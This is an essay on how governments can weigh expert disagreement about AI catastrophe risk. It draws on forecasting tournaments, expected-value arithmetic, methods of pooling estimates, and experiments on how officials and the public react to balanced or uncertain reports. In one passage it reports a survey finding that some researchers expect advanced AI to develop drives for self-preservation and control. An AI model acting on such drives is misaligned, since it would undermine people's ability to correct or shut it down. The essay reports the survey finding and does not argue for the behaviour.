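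The two groups' forecasts rested on different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. The groups therefore disagreed about what counts as evidence, which does not fit neatly into any of the five kinds of disagreement that "experts disagree" can cover. More facts about AI would help resolve this dispute only if both groups accepted them as relevant.

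### What later surveys found

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give a minister little reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

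The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The phrase "experts disagree" therefore describes only about half of the variation. If the minister listened to just one adviser, she would still face that adviser's uncertainty.

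In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In 2022 superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than experts did, but on the newer question they expected faster progress than the experts. The views of the sceptics of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters now think about the speed of AI.

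The experts may well be underestimating that speed. They expected the length of these tasks to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, close to the older trend of doubling about every seven months. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute writes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A minister who uses the panel's dates should prepare for earlier ones. But she should not raise its estimates of catastrophe by the same amount, because the 2023 sceptics thought catastrophe unlikely even though they expected powerful AI.

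Policymakers should also check exactly what the panel was forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers found an error concerning a question about how the panel itself would later judge events. The 2026 question about AGI has a similar form. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That is a forecast of expert opinion, which may differ from a forecast of the technology.

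*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that we could always switch it off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These are correlations between answers, and many respondents probably mixed the two views.

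Whether Field's experts appear to agree depends on the statement. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve research. A balanced report could truthfully cite either figure, but each would give readers a very different impression.

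Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Most respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that safety researchers should begin by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and stayed sceptical. People who are already worried may also be more likely to learn the vocabulary. The sample was small. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

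Experts also disagree about remedies, even when they broadly accept that a problem exists. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, asked 54 specialists about five remedies: government regulation, watermarks, media literacy, enforcement by online platforms and technical detection. For each remedy, between 63% and 74% of the specialists rated its effectiveness at least five out of seven. But when they had to rank the five, the average ranks ran from 2.98 to 3.28, close to the three that every remedy would average if they disagreed completely. Media literacy came first for 26% of them and last for 24%.

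Loth and colleagues conclude that governments should combine the remedies. This is reasonable if there is money for all five, but a minister with a fixed budget needs a ranking, and the experts could not agree on one. They might have agreed more if the survey had asked them to rank the remedies separately for each problem. They rated fake video as the greatest threat in politics, text in health and audio in finance, though with so few respondents these differences are uncertain. A specialist thinking of election videos and one thinking of false medical advice could rank watermarks differently even if they agreed about both cases.

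The word "catastrophe" causes the same trouble. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. But $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms could count as a catastrophe in that survey, so someone could accept these estimates and also the sceptics' much lower 0.12% by 2100.

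### One measure at three prices

Now suppose the minister is considering a measure that would halve the risk of a disaster whose loss is 100 units. Its expected value is the probability of the disaster, times one half, times 100. One adviser puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 20%, roughly like the two groups in 2023. The measure is worth 0.05 units to the first adviser and 10 to the second. Whether their disagreement matters depends on what the measure costs:

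| Cost of the measure | Worth buying at 0.1%? | Worth buying at 20%? | Probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Yes | Yes | 0.04% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 2% |
| 20 | No | No | 40% |

The advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 200, but the minister has to choose between them only if the cost falls between 0.05 and 10. The cost of a serious restriction on AI companies could easily fall within this wide range. The calculation helps her find out where the disagreement matters, but does not resolve it.

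One sceptic in the 2023 study said that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. If that disaster counted as a loss of 100 units, halving the risk would be worth 0.5 units at 1% and 12.5 at 25%. The sceptic would be right about a measure that halved the risk and cost less than 0.5 units, because it would be worth taking at either probability. But a measure that cost five units would be worth taking only if the risk were 25%.

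### Averaging the two advisers

An official who doesn't want to present two numbers might average them, but this gives the sceptical adviser almost no influence on the result. The simple average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, which makes the measure worth about five units, so the minister would adopt it at a cost of one. If the sceptical adviser changed his estimate from 0.1% to zero, the value would fall only from 5.03 to 5.

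Another method averages the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean of 999 and 4, the square root of their product, is about 63. Odds of 1 to 63 are a probability of about 1.6%, so the measure is worth only 0.78 and the minister should not pay one unit for it. The two methods therefore lead to opposite decisions from the same two estimates.

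Neither formula is always right. If the minister thinks that one adviser is correct and the other mistaken, and that each is equally likely to be the correct one, the simple average gives the right expected loss. If both advisers have read the same evidence and judged it differently, the case for averaging the odds is better. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends logarithmic pooling for that situation, which gives the same 1.6% when the two advisers are weighted equally. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on combining such estimates, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple averages too. An adviser who gives the minister one combined figure should also give her the original two, because the choice of formula may determine her decision.

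### Which information is worth buying

The minister could pay for research before she decides. If the measure costs either 0.02 or 20, she should pay nothing to learn which adviser is right, because the answer wouldn't change her decision.

If it costs one unit and she thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, she would buy it without further research. Half the time, she would spend one unit for a benefit of 0.05. Learning the truth first would save her 0.95 in those cases, so that research is worth up to 0.475 on average, minus any harm done while she waited.

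No real study could show the minister which adviser is right. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of how much participants would learn from the better questions for 2030. In one, a sceptic starts at 1%, with a 20% chance of an answer that raises the estimate to 3.37% and an 80% chance of one that lowers it to 0.41%. The measure breaks even at 2%, so a minister who shared this view would buy it only after the worrying answer, and the information would be worth about 0.14 units to her. In the other, a concerned participant starts at 25% and moves to either 6.2% or 29.7%. A minister who agreed would buy the measure in both cases, so the research would be worth nothing for this decision.

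She might do better to study the measure itself. At a probability of 20%, a measure that costs 1 is worth buying if it cuts the risk by at least 5%, so she could check whether it does. At the sceptical adviser's 0.1%, even removing the risk completely would be worth only 0.1. That adviser would still reject the measure if given further proof that it works, but would accept a version that cost less than 0.05.

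### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles the development of superintelligent AI closely enough. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because the relevant physics is well understood and many small impacts provide data. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a trustworthy model of either. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter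 of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not make these estimates reliable. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Such events are so rare that his error barely affects his score. Detecting it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

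Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. For example, a ban on publishing powerful models would burden researchers and small companies, who could fairly ask where the 20% came from.

Defenders of forecasting reply that the minister's decision implies a probability even if she refuses to write one down. She is acting as if the risk were below 2% if she rejects the measure that costs one unit, and above 2% if she adopts it. Calling the risk "negligible" or "serious" also implies a rough number, but one that is harder for anyone else to check. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development would be likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers pointed out that if nobody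 can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

The reply is correct, but her decision also depends on how large she thinks the loss would be and how well the measure would work, so nobody can work out her probability from the decision alone. And even if every choice implies a probability, she has no particular reason to adopt a forecaster's.

The minister can start from the decision. A risk analyst whom Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, quoted on his blog recommends this order because people care about such probabilities mainly when a specific choice depends on them. For the measure that costs one, she would ask her advisers whether the risk is above 2% and why. This is easier to answer than a request for an exact figure, and she could explain the threshold to the public. Starting from the decision does not fully answer the objection, since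 credible estimates lie on both sides of 2%. When credible estimates lie on both sides of the threshold for a costly restriction, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts alone are not enough.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He compares the problem to a die with three visible sides, one of which has a star. Someone might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and as many as four could. Similarly, an expert who says 25% may have a lot of evidence both for and against a catastrophe, or almost none of either. By Lohn's arithmetic, the sceptics and the concerned could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

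These questions would show the minister how much her advisers are guessing, but would often leave her less sure what to do. In Lohn's example, the concerned group assigns 0.05% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.15% to evidence against it, and the rest to ignorance. If the minister treated those figures as limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always valid, the measure would be worth anything from 0.025 to almost 50 units. She could justify paying 0.02 units for it, but could not tell whether one unit, or even 20, was too much.

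Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts that people can check within a few years, such as how AI will perform on realistic tasks or affect jobs. On existential risk, they want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies could qualify, because it would also stop ordinary thieves. But this rule would reject some measures that sceptics' own risk estimates would justify. A measure that cost 0.02 and had no benefit besides reducing existential risk would fail, although even an adviser who put the risk at 0.1% would tell the minister to buy it.

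## Experiments with officials who are told what experts think

A break-even probability is useful only to a minister who will change her mind when her advisers give her reason to. Researchers have tested whether real officials do this, mostly with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

Such a study can test whether officials change their beliefs, the policies they say they support, or how they actually vote and spend money. A new belief is only weak evidence of a new decision. For example, a councillor can learn what most economists think of rent control and still vote for it because her constituents want it.

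### One sentence about what experts concluded

In *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed 690 state and local policymakers and legislative staff in the United States, split almost evenly between the parties. The survey covered needle exchanges (programmes that give drug users clean needles), genetically modified food and rent control. Respondents first read a short two-sided description. For needle exchanges, it said that the programmes reduce the spread of disease but that some people think they encourage drug use.

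A randomly chosen group then read one more sentence, saying that experts at several universities had examined the issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use. The matching sentences said that genetically modified food is safe to eat and that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing. Lee then asked what share of the relevant experts held this view, and how far the respondent supported the policy. Converted roughly to the scales on the questionnaire, the extra sentence had these effects:

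| Issue | Rise in the share of experts thought to agree | Shift towards the experts' side, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 8 percentage points | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Genetically modified food | 6 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Rent control | 11 percentage points | 0.5 |

The belief measure is weaker than it sounds because it records officials' estimates of what experts think, not their own views on needles or food. An official who reads that experts reached a conclusion can raise her estimate of how many experts accept it without accepting it herself. Stated support is the better test, and it changed by about half a point on two of the three issues.

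Lee concludes that policymakers moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited them, but the results in his appendix are more mixed. There, he counts only whether respondents sided with the experts. By the arithmetic he applies to genetically modified food, the sentence about rent control persuaded about 41% of the Republicans who had not already opposed the policy, but only about 6% of such Democrats. More Republicans than Democrats disliked rent control to begin with. Lee accepts that this way of counting gives stronger evidence that officials favour conclusions that suit them.

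Lee later showed the sentence to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. Those who had agreed least with the experts changed their answers the most, which Gaines, who summarized the study for the American Political Science Association, stresses. But they changed barely more than the undecided officials did, and the clearer difference was with those who already agreed. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got nearly identical results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

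Lee's comparison group read something like a short balanced report, with one claim and what "some people think" against it. The other group read the same text plus a conclusion, which shifted their views. So a panel that reaches a conclusion but leaves it out of its report probably gives up some influence. But none of Lee's respondents read that experts disagree, so the experiment does not show what happens when there is no conclusion to report.

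### Rent control in two experiments

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, researchers describe their 2025 experiment, in which they varied the quality of the evidence they showed to 232 elected local officials. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws, and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote.

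Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly twice Lee's effect, while weak evidence barely changed it. The article does not mention a group that saw no evidence, so it is unclear what the researchers compared the weak evidence with. They recruited by email from a database of more than 15,000 officials, and the few who answered may care more about evidence than their colleagues.

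Both experiments included rent control, and they moved officials in opposite directions. Lee's respondents became more opposed to it after reading that economists had found no increase in the overall availability of affordable housing. In the 2025 experiment, strong research on rent control raised support by more than a full point. Both sets of research findings may be right, since rent control could protect existing tenants without adding homes. But a councillor who saw only one set would have responded sensibly to good evidence while knowing only part of what the research found. That risk is a better argument for balanced reports than neutrality is. It also shows that whoever chooses the evidence has a lot of influence over officials' views.

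Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in US state and local agencies to choose between research studies. The officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own. They did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though a good experiment is usually better at showing what a policy caused.

Policymakers also give recommendations a lot of weight. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes meant to raise enrolment. They would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a reduction larger than the total effect of most real programmes. They would accept a similar reduction, 6.4 points, for evidence from an evaluation in the same country. An adviser who never recommends anything gives up this influence. The same result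 also supports withholding recommendations, because a recommendation could lead officials to choose a worse programme over a better one.

### Thirty climate models

None of those studies showed officials how far experts' forecasts differ. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues came closer in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, although the disagreement was between models, not people. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, they interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, over half of them active negotiators.

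Each policymaker first gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, and more than 4°C. The interviewers then described one future path for emissions and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. Finally, the policymaker gave new probabilities for that path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, while 18% left all four of their answers unchanged. The average distance from the forecasts, on a measure that combines the four probabilities, fell by only about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did.

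Bosetti and colleagues set a demanding standard by treating full adoption as the rational response for anyone who is not a climate scientist or does not have private information about the models. The interviewers asked respondents to take the emissions path as given, but some may have doubted it and adjusted their answers. Negotiators may also have hesitated to state a number that conflicted with their country's position. The researchers could not rule out either possibility, and both would make the officials look more stubborn about the science than they were.

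The interviewers presented the forecasts in three ways. Some policymakers saw only the average and the range containing 90% of the forecasts. Others also saw the models outside that range, and a third group saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts in three of the four temperature bands, and they found the chart just as credible as the others did. Business students simulating a climate negotiation moved further towards the forecasts than the policymakers did, but the format made no difference to them. These figures come from the preprint. The journal corrected the final article, *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, in April 2017.

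Showing the full spread did not make these officials dismiss the science, and may have made them take it more seriously. A panel on AI could copy the third chart by plotting each expert's probability of a catastrophe as a dot instead of writing that "some experts" are worried. This might work less well for AI, because all three climate charts had an average and a range to rely on, whereas the forecasts that participants brought to the 2023 adversarial collaboration ran from 0.0000001% to 65%. An official who saw those dots would learn how the experts are divided, but not which number to use.

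### Officials who pay too little attention to uncertainty

A report can state the uncertainty correctly and still mislead if readers ignore it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared officials with an ideal reader who gives each result the weight that its precision deserves. If the reader expected an effect of *m* and a study finds *y*, her new estimate is

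*m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = *v*₀ / (*v*₀ + *v*₁).

Here *v*₀ is the variance of her own belief, a measure of how unsure she is, and *v*₁ is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose she expected a programme to raise school enrolment by 4 percentage points and a study finds 10. If both variances are 4, *k* is one half and her new estimate should be 7. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 12, *k* is one quarter and her new estimate should be only 5.5.

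Vivalt and Coville surveyed 162 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops (31% of those eligible) and others at the two banks' headquarters. The respondents included government officials, aid staff and researchers. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects before and after seeing results whose size and precision varied at random.

The officials distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, and they reacted more to good news than to bad. Together, these two errors could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than the ideal reader would. Their own margins of uncertainty were 31% too narrow. Researchers did not make these errors significantly less than officials. The officials did begin with higher hopes and more confidence than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

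A minister may therefore not discount a forecast enough when AI experts attach a wide range to it. As a partial remedy, Vivalt and Coville found that showing respondents the number of people in a study made them pay more attention to precision than showing them the equivalent confidence interval. Gladstone AI's range of 4% to 20% might have impressed officials less if the same sentence had included the number of people it came from, which was five to ten. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment concerned studies of aid programmes and not polls of experts.

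### When officials must draw the conclusion themselves

A balanced report leaves readers to work out what the evidence means for policy. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested how well 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development, then Britain's aid ministry, did a similar task. Each looked at a small table of results and chose which of two conclusions it supported. Some read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same numbers came from a study of the minimum wage.

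On the skin cream question, 65% of respondents chose correctly, compared with only 45% on the minimum wage question, which is worse than guessing. People who wanted more equal incomes more often misread data showing that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor, and people who accepted larger income differences more often misread data showing that it had helped them. But respondents with the most extreme views were only 6 or 7 percentage points less accurate than those in the middle, so political preference, measured this way, explains only part of the 20-point gap. The minimum wage question also took more explaining and may have been harder.

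Wording had a larger effect. The staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The gamble was chosen by 22% of them, compared with 65% when the same options were stated as deaths. Anyone who writes about AI risk has to make similar choices about wording, whether or not the report recommends a policy.

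Banuri and colleagues also tested discussion as a remedy. At a retreat for the British department's economists, 39 pairs answered the questions again after discussing them. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, perhaps partly because they had seen it before, but the effect of wording did not shrink. The researchers suggest that discussion helps when a question has a right answer that people recognize once someone points it out. If so, discussion would help more with disputes about present facts than with disputes about how much risk to accept.

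### Officials who learn that a policy failed

Evidence can also change what officials think of research itself. Guglielmo Briscese and John List tested small financial incentives for opening college savings accounts, which most US states offer, and found no significant increase in participation. They then surveyed officials who run such programmes and told a randomly chosen group of them about the result.

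According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the informed officials became less interested in expanding the incentives and more interested in funding new evaluations. They also became more doubtful about similar programmes elsewhere and about the scientific approach in general. The institute's summary does not give the number of officials or the size of these effects.

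Briscese and List (2026) have since described the result differently, writing in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that officials who saw the disappointing result showed "reduced demand for experimentation". The two accounts conflict on whether officials wanted more research or less. A panel on AI would most want to know this if it hopes that reporting uncertainty will lead governments to fund studies.

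Their 2026 plan for a second experiment could help settle this. They aim to survey between 100 and 300 state officials about a trial of letters that told employees how much their colleagues saved, which also had no effect. One group will learn only the result, another will also learn why the study is reliable, and a third will learn neither. All the officials will divide a hypothetical budget of $100,000. They will also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes, a free research partnership with the University of Chicago and a $1,000 donation to charity. This second choice is small but has real consequences, because the tickets determine which prize the winner gets.

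### From an answer to a decision

Almost all of this research stops before an official decides anything:

| Study | Belief | Stated preference | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Share of experts who agree | Support for three policies | Not measured |
| Good Authority | Quality of the evidence | Support for four policies | Not measured |
| Nakajima | Effectiveness of education policies | Choice between studies | Not measured |
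| Vivalt and colleagues | Not measured | Choice between hypothetical programmes | Not measured |
| Bosetti and colleagues | Probability of each level of warming | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vivalt and Coville | Expected effects of programmes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Banuri and colleagues | What a table of data shows | Choice between hypothetical treatments | Not measured |
| Briscese and List | Predicted results of trials | Use of money for expansion or research | Lottery tickets, in the planned experiment |

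The exception is *How Research Affects Policy*, an experiment in Brazilian municipalities by Jonas Hjort and colleagues. They told mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers work, gave them template letters, and measured whether the policy went into effect.

Mayors who received the finding also received a letter that was ready to send, so this treatment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the template. Most balanced reports on AI offer nothing comparable. Reminder letters are also cheap, and a mayor can probably send them without defeating an organized opponent. Passing a law on AI testing is much harder. In California, an expert report called outside evaluation essential, but legislators still removed audits from the bill during negotiations. A half-point increase in support on a questionnaire might not last through negotiations like those.

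### Hiding behind "the science"

Leaders can use expert advice to avoid responsibility for a decision they have already made. *Policymaking During Crises* (Moore and MacKenzie, 2020) describes two ways of doing this. A leader can dismiss unwelcome experts as political, or claim to be only "following the science", as the British government repeatedly did during the pandemic. Both hide that experts may reasonably disagree and that facts alone cannot settle a political choice.

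They propose publishing the disagreement together with the reasons for it. Suppose experts' models use different assumptions about how face masks affect transmission, so the experts disagree about whether the public should wear them. Once these assumptions are public, a minister who says that science required her decision has to explain why she preferred one set to the other. Publishing the disagreement also makes it easier for her to reverse the decision later, because people already know the case for the alternative and the reversal looks less like backing down.

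Moore and MacKenzie propose several ways to present expert disagreement. Committees could issue carefully written minority reports, or vote, as US expert committees have done on whether to classify a substance as a carcinogen. A standing committee drawn from many disciplines could debate in public, which would stop leaders from choosing their own advisers. Rival experts could also question each other before an audience, as in a tribunal.

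The opposing worry is that published disagreement lets a leader pick whichever expert is convenient. There is some evidence that people tend to favor conclusions that suit them. The Republicans in Lee's study accepted the economists' view of rent control much more readily than the Democrats did, and the aid professionals misread data that conflicted with their politics. Senator Wiener's office quoted the "growing" evidence of extreme AI risks and dropped the word "unclear". But none of these cases compares leaders who had a published disagreement with leaders who did not. Keeping disagreement private doesn't prevent convenient choices either, since a minister can take private advice from an agreeable expert without anyone knowing whom she ignored.

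The evidence for Moore and MacKenzie's political argument is no better. They cite research suggesting that groups judge arguments better when members challenge each other and a study of how the public reacts to numerical uncertainty. Neither shows that a leader becomes more candid once dissent is public. The British government claimed to follow the science while the membership of its emergency advisory group was secret, but it might have made the same claim if the group had met in public.

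Their argument is still the more convincing one for reports that give numbers and reasons. If a panel votes nine to one and publishes both cases, a minister can side with the lone dissenter, but everyone will see that she did and can read why the other nine disagreed. If the panel writes only that some experts hold one view and others another, as the AI safety reports often do, she can side with either without political consequences.

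### How much of this applies to AI

None of these experiments gave officials a report on AI or told them that AI experts disagree. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point for judging how they might react, because it surveyed what officials already thought. The survey questioned 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it.

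Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The surveys cannot show whether ChatGPT, the press or something else caused these changes, but they show that officials' views on AI were not settled. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. In Lee's survey, by contrast, between 69% and 94% of officials, depending on the issue and the level of government, said they knew at least a little about it.

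Officials with weaker opinions may be easier to persuade, so expert statements about AI could move local officials by more than Lee's half a point. In Paris, policymakers who were not negotiating ended up closer to the models' forecasts if they had less confidence in their own estimates. The negotiators stayed further from the forecasts, and their confidence made no such difference. Ministers and legislators who have taken a public position on AI are probably more like the negotiators than like a county commissioner who has hardly thought about it.

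The survey by Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about many of the policies, which suggests that their disagreement may not come from different beliefs about risk. A report that only describes risks could therefore persuade both parties without much changing their disagreement about policy.

The effect of "experts disagree" on support for regulation is harder to predict. Even if hearing about agreement raises support for a policy, hearing about disagreement would not necessarily lower it, because officials who hear nothing may already assume that experts are divided. In Lee's experiment, officials who had not read the experts' conclusion guessed, on average, that between about 48% and 65% of experts shared it, depending on the issue. If officials assume a similar split among AI experts, they would learn little from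 the words "experts disagree", while a count of nine to one might surprise them. An experiment could test this by giving some officials only the statement that experts disagree, others the count, and others the count with each side's reasons, and then recording how they vote on a real proposal.

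## Experiments on how the public reads balance and uncertainty

A minister who regulates AI will have to defend the rule to voters, and her opponents will tell voters that experts disagree. How citizens understand that phrase affects what she can do, even if she has read the report carefully. Public samples also suit research on wording because researchers can recruit thousands of people and change a sentence or two at a time, while most of the experiments with officials had only a few hundred participants.

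### One comment from each side

Some news organizations, including the BBC, try to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and also saying where most experts stand, according to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested an ideal version of this remedy by showing readers exactly how many experts held each view.

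In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four economic statements and saw how a panel of leading US economists had judged it. About half also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed. The last column of the table, calculated from Koehler's figures, gives the chance that two economists picked at random would hold the same view.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Two economists hold the same view |
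|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The comments made readers see less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the economists mostly agreed, but made little difference on the other two statements. Readers of the comments were also less likely to say that the economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy. These effects were small, but everyone had the exact percentages on the same screen.

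The comments could also mislead readers about what the dissent meant. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." This economist objected to calling efficiency "welfare", so readers who inferred opposition to the policy were wrong.

Koehler ran three similar experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read extracts from the best and the worst review. In the third experiment, these extracts lowered the average estimate for the well-reviewed films only slightly, from 88.9 to 84.0. But the average rating of how much the critics agreed fell from 3.63 to 2.53, about one standard deviation. When Koehler showed two typical reviews instead, the rating rose to 4.48.

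People can apparently use the numbers fairly well and still think the experts are divided. The economics experiment also suggests this, since the comments had no clear effect on how well readers predicted the views of 20 more economists but did change their general impression of agreement and their answer about policy. A voter might remember that 93% of experts agree and still feel that the question is too disputed for the government to act.

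Koehler did not test why the numbers failed to correct the impression, but he suggests several reasons. People often fail to allow for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, although they knew he was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make readers imagine two equal camps and move their estimates towards the middle. The conflict itself may also make people less sure of everything they have read. Any of these could explain why the comments distorted readers' impressions most where experts mostly agreed, since opinion on the other statements was already near the middle.

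Koehler cites several experiments in which numbers and statements of consensus reduced the effect of false balance, though they did not always remove it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasizing the consensus on climate change led readers to give less weight to people who deny it.

### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

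Disagreement is one of four kinds of uncertainty that Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, distinguish. They reviewed 48 publications that reported 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total. The examples in this table apply their categories to AI:

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effect on belief, trust or intentions |
|---|---|---|
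| Experts or studies conflict ("consensus") | "Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve" | Mostly negative |
| A number has a range or probability ("technical") | "The test would miss 5% to 15% of faults" | Mostly positive or none |
| Something is missing ("deficient") | "Nobody has yet studied this risk in hospitals" | Mixed |
| Science may change ("scientific") | "This is the best evidence now, but it may change" | Mixed, and rarely tested |

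Seventeen of the publications found negative effects from disagreement. Gustafson and Rice write that none found a positive effect, and that no experiment found a negative effect from ranges and probabilities. The overall pattern is clear, but their table of results contains an exception to each claim. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved readers' view of the state of scientific knowledge. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, a range made people trust the source more but think it less expert.

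"Negative" also covers some reasonable reactions. By the table's codes, the only negative effect in seven of the 17 publications was that readers thought the scientists were less certain or felt less certain themselves. Readers should react this way when experts really are divided, but it was a mistake in the vaccine and climate experiments because the disagreement there was largely false. Only four of the 17 clearly recorded a loss of credibility, which would be a more serious problem for a panel that reports a real dispute.

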